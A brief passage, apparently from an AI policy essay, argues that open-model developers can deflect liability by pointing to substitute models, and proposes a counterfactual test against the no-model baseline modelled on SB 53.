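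A narrow gap also weakens lawsuits, because each developer can argue that the criminal would have used another open model. Legislators could block this argument by requiring courts to ask what the attacker could have done without any foundation model, as SB 53 does for public information.
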